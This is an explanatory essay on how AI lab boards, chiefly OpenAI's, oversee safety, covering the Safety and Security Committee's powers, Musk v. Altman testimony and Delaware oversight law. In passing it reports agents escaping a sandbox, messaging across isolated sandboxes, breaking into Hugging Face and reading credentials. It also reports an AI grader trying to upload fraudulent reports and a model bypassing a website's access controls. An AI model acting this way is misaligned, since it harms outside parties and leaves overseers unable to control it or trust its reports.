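# How AI lab boards oversee safety and security, and why independent directors can be sidelined

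## What a lab's board does and why it depends on others for information

A board of directors has final legal authority over a company or nonprofit. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs the organisation by hiring staff, directing the work and launching products. At an AI lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, the board also makes the final decision inside the company on whether a model is safe enough to release and whether the lab protects its systems well enough.

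Most of what outsiders know about how boards do this comes from one lab, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in November 2023 its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within five days. In spring 2026 several of the people involved testified in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the founders' charitable purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed the claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. But the case was about OpenAI's mission, and the verdict did not settle who had told the board what.

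### Board, management and independent directors

In an ordinary start-up, directors mainly look after money. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, insist on board seats to reduce their risk. The board hires and fires senior managers, approves pay and budgets, and advises on long-term decisions such as a sale of the company. It answers to the stockholders, and the same investment firms often hold most of the votes, so directors have good reason to read the accounts closely.

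A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors owe their duties to the organisation itself. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk v. Altman that these duties are care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Care roughly means being properly informed before deciding, and loyalty means putting the organisation's interests ahead of one's own. The board oversees the officers but does not do their work. One of its most important tasks is to select and evaluate the chief executive, and Schizer said that a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

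Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his criticisms of OpenAI rested on facts they asked him to assume. His general account of directors' duties is conventional and does not depend on those facts. When OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, pressed him on his ignorance of AI technology, Schizer answered that he did not need to know about AI to say what a nonprofit board is responsible for. That is a fair answer for an expert witness, but a director needs some knowledge of AI to carry out those responsibilities.

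OpenAI now mixes the two models. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The duty is stricter on safety and security matters, where the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this term, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring. The rule's reach depends on what counts as a safety matter, and the review notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

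An independent director is not an employee of the company. Stricter definitions also exclude anyone with a significant financial tie to it, so the number of independent directors depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists every member of the Foundation's board except Altman as independent. *Not For Private Gain* accepts that Altman is the only manager on the board but objects that most of the other directors have business links to OpenAI or interests in the sector. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports the recent appointments of David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. Both have such links, since they run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Nobody has shown that these ties have swayed a decision, and the review claims only that they could.

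Outside directors, even those who meet the strictest definition of independence, see very little of the lab's work between meetings. An employee on the board sees that work every day but is less free to object, because they report to the chief executive.

### OpenAI's board from 2015 to 2026

- 2015: The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit. OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, benefits all of humanity.
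- 2018–2019: Musk leaves the board in February 2018, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In 2019 OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control.
- November 2023: The board dismisses Altman on the 17th. He returns on the 22nd with a new board of Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and regains his own seat later, as Fan and Nguyen recount.
- October 2025: The for-profit becomes OpenAI Group PBC. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety and security across the company, stays with the nonprofit's board.
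- July–September 2026: Vélez and Vince join both boards in July. On 9 September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announces that he is joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC.
- December 2026: The New York Times reports that the OpenAI Foundation has become the largest charity in the United States, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

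### The information gap

Directors work part-time. Many have another full-time job or sit on several boards, and few have built an AI model. OpenAI's directors include a retired army general and the two bank chiefs. Others have technical knowledge that is scarce on company boards. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the newest member offered the committee "expertise and assistance" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026).

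Even expert directors would depend for information on the managers they supervise, who usually write the board's briefings, draft its agenda and decide which staff will present. Directors may ask any question, but they first have to suspect that there is something to ask about.

Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 until Altman's return in 2023. In a deposition that Musk's lawyers played in court, she said the nonprofit structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed. By late 2023, she said, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

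The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, said on a podcast that the board learned of it on Twitter. In the same interview, she accused Altman of withholding information for years and sometimes lying outright (Fortune, 2024). She repeated her account of the ChatGPT launch under oath. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time of the launch, gave the same account under oath and testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about it, according to the courtroom notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she has children with Musk and his lawyers represented her. But she had left the board before it dismissed Altman, and she sent him a message of support afterwards, which makes it harder to attribute her account to an old grudge from the boardroom.

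Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty in general terms. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he replied "I believe so" when asked on cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy. Taken alone, the ChatGPT episode could have happened without anyone lying. Managers decide what is important enough to bring to the board, so a launch they regard as minor may never reach the agenda, which leaves directors as uninformed as if they had been lied to.

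Sometimes management does not know either. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. As early as May, a team at OpenAI had noticed AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) using an improvised message board to communicate between sandboxes that should have kept them apart, but the team did not grasp what this meant. In late June staff connected suspicious activity to a running test and advised that stopping it "was not required". Around 700 agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had gone public and told the police.

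Managers could not have briefed the board on something they had failed to recognise, even if they were candid. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

As far as outsiders can tell, the committee has few resources of its own. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the SSC's part-time members have any dedicated staff. The 2025 agreements require the company to provide the nonprofit with people and resources, but the contract that sets out the details is secret. More staff would help, but if the company supplies them, the directors will still rely indirectly on the organisation they oversee.

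### Why safety is harder to see than the accounts

A director can tell whether the company is making money because accounting rules define revenue, an outside auditor checks the figures, and last year's numbers provide a comparison. Safety has no equivalent set of settled measures. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which Robertson and colleagues took to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. Her description is dated, since she left the board in 2023 and conceded that OpenAI's methods had been growing less slapdash. But safety is still hard to measure, and the difficulty differs for each thing a board has to watch.

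Directors can misjudge how dangerous a model is even when the reports they receive are accurate. A test result records what a model did under particular conditions, and the model may act differently under others. General assurances are also easy to misread. OpenAI uses monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but the company admitted that these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A briefing on OpenAI's monitoring could have been accurate about most of its systems and still have left directors with the false belief that these evaluations were monitored.

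Misuse, by contrast, happens when customers use the lab's models. If managers report that the lab's filters blocked fewer dangerous requests, a director cannot tell from that figure alone whether people made fewer such requests or more of them got past the filters. Revenue figures can mislead too, but the company at least has records of its own sales, while it has no record of the harm that its filters missed.

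Directors need to hear about a release before it happens, because they can't delay a launch they learn about a month later. Timing matters less with financial accounts, which mostly describe past events and can usually still be acted on a month late. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had wrongly told others that it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depends on the assumption, which was Musk's version of events, but the principle holds either way because a harmless outcome does not show that anyone had checked.

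The gravest security loss would be theft of a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Copying leaves the original in place, so a report of "no known thefts" may mean only that nobody has detected one. Other breaches can go undetected too. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, which a balance sheet would not have shown.

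### Information, authority and willingness to act

Besides better information, a board's members need the legal or contractual authority to make management change course, and they must be willing to use it when doing so is expensive. A board can have any two of these without the third.

If Toner and Zilis are right, OpenAI's board had not heard about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT beforehand, so it lacked the information it needed to question the launch. The board had the authority to postpone ChatGPT or to demand more testing first. There is also little reason to doubt that it was willing to act, since four of its members dismissed the chief executive a year later.

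A non-voting observer may attend board meetings and see board papers but has no authority over the board's decisions. Kolter holds this position on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. If it were his only position, he could read an alarming report and argue for delaying a release, but the directors could approve the release anyway. His authority comes from chairing the SSC, which can require the company to reduce a risk, up to halting a release.

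A committee's unwillingness to act is harder to document because it leaves little trace. A committee with full power to stop a launch might read that a safeguard has failed a test and that repairs will take a month. If a competitor is about to release a similar model and managers are confident that the flaw is minor, the committee may approve the launch anyway. Refusing can have very serious consequences. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned, according to Fan and Nguyen.

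There is some evidence of a board committee using its power in quieter times. Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise severely critical, calls this encouraging. The testimony is good evidence that the committee has real authority, but weaker evidence that the directors are willing to use it, because a request that management accepts without argument requires little of them, and the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

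## Setting up a safety committee and giving it authority

A board can oversee safety as a whole or give the job to a committee. The full board holds all the legal power, so it can stop a launch without anyone else's approval. But it also has to deal with budgets, pay and fundraising, and the chief executive usually has a seat. A committee can meet more often, build up expertise and discuss a model without the chief executive in the room. But directors outside the committee may stop following the subject, and the committee has only the power the board delegates to it.

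OpenAI set up a safety committee in May 2024. Within eighteen months, it had changed the committee's chair, most of its members and its powers.

### OpenAI's committee in 2024

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could at first only advise the board. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May. Its members were four directors (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman) and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards, after which it would make recommendations to the full board.

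OpenAI set up the committee at an awkward time. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a research team on controlling very advanced AI, had left earlier that month, and OpenAI had then dissolved the team. In *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, Morris (2024) reported that Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Morris described Altman as the new committee's leader, but Taylor was the chair. Altman's membership was still a problem, because the committee would review the work of a company he ran and report to a board on which he sat.

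Managers can be useful members of a safety committee. The five employees knew the models far better than any outside director and could answer technical questions on the spot. But their presence is a problem when the committee is discussing management itself, because a head of security may hesitate to call security underfunded in front of the chief executive. A committee can get most of this knowledge by inviting staff to present and then discussing what it heard without them.

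OpenAI moved to that model on 16 September 2024. The committee, which included Altman, had recommended independent governance in its review, in effect proposing a version of itself without him. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the SSC would become an "independent Board oversight committee" under Zico Kolter, who had joined the board that summer. D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, the retired general, stayed on. Altman and Taylor left, and none of the listed members were employees.

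The committee also gained the power to oversee launches, "including having the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". But it would do so "along with the full board", and OpenAI did not explain what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the rest of the board did not.

OpenAI promised committee members briefings from company leaders on the safety tests of major models, reports on how models behaved after release, and "regular engagement" with the safety and security teams. The committee would also approve the framework that set the criteria for a launch. The briefings and reports would give members a fair amount of material, but management prepares it. The announcement did not mention a right to demand a particular document or question a particular employee.

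### Advising, delaying and approving

A committee that only advises leaves decisions with people who can weigh safety against the organisation's other needs. Its part-time members can't be accused of running the company. But management can ignore their advice, and outsiders may never find out.

Directors with the power to delay a launch can use it when a question about the model is unanswered, without having to show that the model is dangerous. But the pressure to lift a delay grows every week, and directors have to know about a launch before they can postpone it.

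If the committee has an approval right, which amounts to a veto, a launch can't go ahead until the committee agrees. If management forgets to tell the directors about a model, the model stays unreleased. This is a large advantage for directors who depend on others for their information. But they have to keep up with the company's release schedule, and if they review dozens of launches a year, they may approve most of them without much thought. The committee also shares the blame for any launch it approves.

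### The terms agreed with California and Delaware

OpenAI's safety committee got something close to an approval right in October 2025, when the company sought to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to the change. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Both offices let the restructuring go ahead in return for commitments.

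The main clause on the committee is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. Under it, the SSC "has and will continue to have the authority to require mitigation measures", including halting a model's release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore stop a model that has passed every test in OpenAI's written procedure for judging whether a model is safe enough to launch. The summary in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power in nearly the same words.

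A second, stronger clause requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

Both clauses name only the committee. They drop the 2024 phrase "along with the full board" and don't require a vote of the other directors, so on paper the SSC can act alone. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had, which he described as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". "Request" is weaker than "require", and Kolter used the word again when he testified in 2026. He may only have been polite, since a committee that can require a delay would seldom need to do more than ask for one.

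Observers disagreed about how effective the terms would be. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told KPBS (2025) that they provided for a "pretty active role" for the committee. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Kolter's later testimony about two requested delays is some evidence of the nonprofit doing so, but Weissman was objecting to its whole record.

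The wording also leaves the extent of the approval right unclear. The right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and outsiders have never seen that practice. The committee's other powers come from a written resolution of the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had published neither that resolution nor the terms of the contract.

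The extent of the committee's authority over OpenAI's unreleased models is unclear. The memorandum gives it oversight of "model development and deployment", which ought to include training and internal testing, but the only drastic step the memorandum names is halting a release. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so there was no release to halt. The committee could perhaps have ordered OpenAI to suspend the tests as a "mitigation measure", but no public document settles whether it had that power.

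OpenAI's staff may not have had clear instructions either. Its Preparedness Framework, the written procedure for judging launches, dated from April 2025. In September 2026 the framework still did not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework.

OpenAI can change the committee's authority. It must give the California attorney general advance notice of any material change, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent. If the nonprofit's board decided to narrow the committee's powers, the attorney general would have to decide whether to go to court. This is still more outside oversight than in 2024, when the board could have rewritten the committee's role without telling anyone.

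### Who votes on which board

The OpenAI Foundation's board picks the members of its own committees, so the SSC's independence depends partly on who the other directors are. After the appointments of July and September 2026, the board has eleven members, nine of whom are also directors of the for-profit company.

| Directors | Foundation board | Safety and Security Committee | For-profit company's board |
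|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Votes | Chair | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | Votes | Member | Non-voting observer |
| Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Vote | Members | Vote |
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards), Sam Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Vote | Not members | Vote |

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards know the product plans, and two boards with the same members are unlikely to disagree. On safety, though, occasional disagreement may be the reason for having a second board. Three of the SSC's five members help run the company whose releases they review. Their legal duty on safety is to the mission alone, whichever board they are sitting on, but they will also have heard the company's revenue forecasts, which could influence their judgment. If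 the three agree, they can outvote Kolter and Christiano, the other two members.

The Foundation has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum omits the word "sole" for that power, so others may be able to remove them too. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman could be removed from the company's board and still keep their places on the SSC, which belongs to the nonprofit.

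Kolter's position as chair is only weakly protected. The California memorandum makes him chair at the time of the restructuring, and the Delaware summary names him as chair "initially". After that, the Foundation's board can replace him with someone who is not a director of the company.

Taylor chairs both boards, so his view of the nonprofit matters. When a lawyer in Musk v. Altman asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the company "is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain read this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the nonprofit's oversight role. That may be too harsh a reading of one answer to a question about research staff, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a body whose committee can stop a launch.

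### What the observers can see and do

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, along with any additional information they get about safety and security.

Kolter's right to information covers only what reaches the company's directors. If managers never tell the directors about a failed test, this right doesn't entitle him to hear about it. The nonprofit has a broader right to people and resources from the company, and if the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. In principle, the board could use this right to get the SSC the investigators it seems to lack. But the decision lies with the full board, and most of its members are also directors of the company that would have to provide the investigators.

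Christiano, who joined on 9 September 2026, has the same two roles but does not chair the committee. The OpenAI Foundation announced him as a director of the Foundation, a member of the SSC and "a non-voting observer on the OpenAI Group PBC Board". Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both organisations, which would have given him a vote at the company. This report follows the Foundation's account. The Foundation's announcement does not list the papers that Christiano will receive, and the memorandum guarantees access only for the committee's chair.

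Christiano's appointment probably also meets a deadline. OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Under Delaware's summary, any such director qualifies. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP director" ("NFP" is the nonprofit), which might exclude anyone who was not already on the board in October 2025. The term was meant to increase the number of directors without a stake in the company's decisions, and the appointment does that under either reading.

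### Christiano's recusal and the conflict-of-interest objection

Christiano knows the technical side of the job unusually well. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. He is keeping his post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests advanced models.

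Christiano therefore helps to oversee a company while working for an agency that examines its products. The Foundation says in a footnote that, in his government job, he will recuse himself "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal applies only to his government work, and he takes full part in the committee's work at OpenAI. It also keeps him away from tests of competitors' models, where he might otherwise have had a reason to be severe. As a result, CAISI has lost one of its best-known experts for the work he knows best.

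Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation. It didn't name a critic, but it listed similar moves. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had joined OpenAI in July, and Anthropic had made Chris Liddell, a former deputy White House chief of staff, a director. The newspaper also reported that Christiano had left CAISI for another government safety office, whereas the Foundation describes him as still at CAISI.

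Recusal addresses the most direct concern, that Christiano might go easy on OpenAI in an official test, but it does less about the indirect ones. His colleagues at CAISI will still examine the products of a company he helps oversee. METR, an evaluation group that began inside the Alignment Research Center, took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, while the SSC is overseeing OpenAI's own inquiry into it. None of this shows that anyone has acted improperly. Few people understand these systems well enough to check them, and most of those people have worked with one another.

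Christiano's public statements make it hard to see him as a friendly appointment. On the day he joined, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

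### How other labs assign the job

Christiano was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until 2024, when he left to enter government. The trust works differently from OpenAI's SSC. Its trustees, who may not directly hold company stock, elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. They don't review individual models, so they influence launches through the directors they elect.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public showed that the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything apart from the board seats that the Trust fills, Fortune reported that month. The founders can give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do, without losing that vote. It lapses only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

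The arrangement gives the Trust control over who the directors are, which the SSC lacks. But the SSC has more direct power in a dispute over one model. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They had to tell the board and the Trust their decision before going ahead, but did not need approval from either. The board had to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the Trust.

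Other labs' published safety policies have put these decisions further from the directors. The February 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sent plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to internal councils, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of the same month left the release decision to "a leadership team". xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 relied on employees it called risk owners. None of the three documents disclosed a board committee responsible for the safety of AI models. The companies' boards could still step in, but none of the documents gave a director the specific job of deciding when to.

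### The EU code and two proposals

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, companies commit to defining who oversees the management of large-scale risks, who manages those risks from day to day, and who checks the work. A company can assign oversight to a specific board committee or another suitable independent body, and a smaller company can name a single director instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

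Under the code, companies should also give these overseers adequate staff, money and information, but the overseers need not have the power to stop a release. OpenAI's May 2024 committee included the chief executive and could only make recommendations, yet it might well have satisfied the code's wording on oversight.

Fan and Nguyen propose a mandatory safety committee. A mandate would cover labs that have not disclosed one and make a committee harder to abolish. The mandate's effect would depend on the details that OpenAI changed between 2024 and 2025. A rule that only required a committee to exist would allow the chief executive to chair it. To produce something like OpenAI's present SSC, the rule would have to bar managers from the committee and give it authority over releases. It would also have to set how many members may sit on the company's own board, which OpenAI's terms leave open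 for everyone except the chair.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) considers a body that need not be part of the board of directors. It covers the body's responsibilities, legal form, members and resources, as well as how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company. An outside body can recruit people who would not accept a director's legal duties, and its members need no stake in the company's success. But it has only the powers the company gives it. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees protested against one member. A company would find it harder to drop a body whose powers rest on a contract that a third party can enforce.

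## Getting safety and security reports from management

OpenAI has promised the SSC briefings on tests and reports after release. Directors also need to hear about broken rules, security breaches and disagreements among staff, any of which managers can leave out without intending to deceive anyone.

### What directors need to hear, and when

Evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, are most useful to directors while the launch can still be delayed. But testing often runs until shortly before a launch, and whoever writes the board's summary may cut the caveats to save space. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations before deployment, as Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, noted in a letter to Altman. Directors should get the group's recommendation itself, because management's summary may be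 more favourable.

Errors can also enter a report before any manager sees it. OpenAI uses AI models to grade other models' work. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 6 October one of these graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. Managers who relied on such a report would mislead the board without knowing it.

The board should hear about an exception to the safety rules before it takes effect, for example when a team wants to skip a review. Exceptions are easy to omit from reports because the person making one often believes the rule does not apply. A manager who decides that a new model is only a minor update that needs no review won't report a skipped review.

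Directors should hear about a serious security breach within a day or two, while the facts are still incomplete. Investigators prefer to wait until they can explain what happened, which can take months. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon was talking about informing governments, but the same applies to directors.

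A near miss is a failure of a safeguard that happens to do little or no harm. A quarterly list of near misses would let directors notice when several small failures have the same cause. Staff tend to leave them out because nothing bad happened, and sometimes don't notice them. In June 2026, as Forlini described, an unreleased OpenAI model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The model's written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. The AI grader did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the model's answers correct, so a report based on the grader's scores could have described the test as ordinary. OpenAI now rates the incident as critical.

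Directors also need regular figures on the staff and computing power that safety work receives, compared with what management promised. Management can easily leave out a shortfall because no particular event forces it to report one. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to the team that Jan Leike helped lead. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) recounted that Leike left in May 2024 after concluding that management would not provide the promised resources. A director who had asked every quarter how much the team had received could have checked, long before Leike resigned, whether management was keeping its promise.

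Headcounts can mislead too. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in Musk v. Altman that she heard at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve the team. The Mendocino Voice reported that members could look for other jobs inside OpenAI. If they had all stayed, OpenAI's headcount would not have fallen, even though the team's work had stopped. After the 2026 incidents, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training towards safety, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). To judge that figure, directors would need to know how much computing power safety work had before the change and how much its staff had requested.

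When managers send the board a recommendation, they should include any dissenting views, preferably in the dissenters' own words. Managers usually settle disagreements before a board meeting and present one proposal. This is normally good management, but when a decision about a dangerous model is close, it keeps directors from seeing that.

Part-time directors can't read a report on every failure. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, and a lab will have many more minor failures that it never publishes. The board can set a threshold for what gets reported to it, but managers will decide whether a particular event meets it. A short list of events that management must always report, however minor they seem, would leave less to managers' judgement.

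### The legal minimum in Delaware

Delaware law requires much less than this. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated there, and the state's courts have developed a duty of oversight named after Caremark, a 1996 case about a health care company.

Caremark had paid about $250 million to resolve government claims, including claims that it had paid doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The company had an ethics guide and internal audits, but the directors did not know that employees were breaking the law. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, because he thought the claims against them were weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about lawbreaking.

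The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in Stone v. Ritter (2006). Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. The plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. For years, such claims almost always failed.

Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) showed that shareholders' claims against directors for failing to monitor a company could succeed. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people died. The company had food-safety manuals, and government inspectors visited its plants. But the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers received alarming test results, but the board's minutes recorded only favourable news. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders proceed with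 their claim that the directors had made no good-faith effort to monitor food safety, which it called "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Managers' own safety systems did not satisfy the directors' duty, because those systems did not require anyone to pass the information to the board.

The Boeing decision (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing's board also had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. Management's updates focused on production and business. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the shareholders pursue claims that the directors had set up no reporting system for safety and had then ignored the warning of the first crash. According to the complaint, the directors had treated that crash largely as a public-relations problem.

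Both courts were deciding whether the lawsuits could continue, so they assumed the shareholders' allegations were true. Boeing later settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and no court ruled on whether its directors had acted in bad faith.

An AI lab would struggle to argue that model safety is not mission critical. But a board with a safety committee that receives regular briefings would probably pass the first part of the test, even if the briefings were poor. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company, over an attack in which hackers used its product to enter customers' systems. The responsible committees had not reported to the full board on cybersecurity for more than two years. The court found the reporting inadequate but did not infer bad faith.

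SolarWinds also differed from Blue Bell and Boeing in that its directors had not ignored a specific legal requirement. That distinction once made Caremark hard to use against AI labs, which had few safety laws to break. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Directors who knowingly let managers disregard the framework would therefore face more legal risk than before.

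The duty covers a PBC because it is still a Delaware corporation. Its stockholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company. Members of the public can't sue merely because the company failed to deliver the benefit it promised them.

The directors of a nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation probably owe the same minimum of oversight, but a nonprofit has no stockholders who could sue, so an attorney general would usually have to enforce it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California know OpenAI's structure from the 2025 negotiations. However, they would still need to find out that reports were not reaching the directors, and they have even less contact with the lab than the directors do.

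### What OpenAI's directors were not told in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that reviewed models before release. The DSB was not part of the board of directors, so the directors relied on managers to tell them what it had decided.

In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. If Hagey is right, Altman made a false statement to the directors about a safety approval, which is more serious than an omission, though he may have been mistaken about what the DSB had done rather than lying. Hagey also drew on accounts from insiders at a company where several insiders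 had fallen out with each other.

The second incident in Hagey's account is better corroborated. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's prior approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. Hagey wrote that they found out when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, but told The New York Times in June 2024 that a small test had used an early version of the model and that the DSB had approved it only afterwards. That statement does not show what Altman knew or when. Because Microsoft ran the test, OpenAI's managers may also have learned of it late.

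ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 fell in the same period. When Toner testified about the directors' surprise, she said, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Zilis objected to a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her complaint is partly about procedure, so it would stand even if ChatGPT had been safe.

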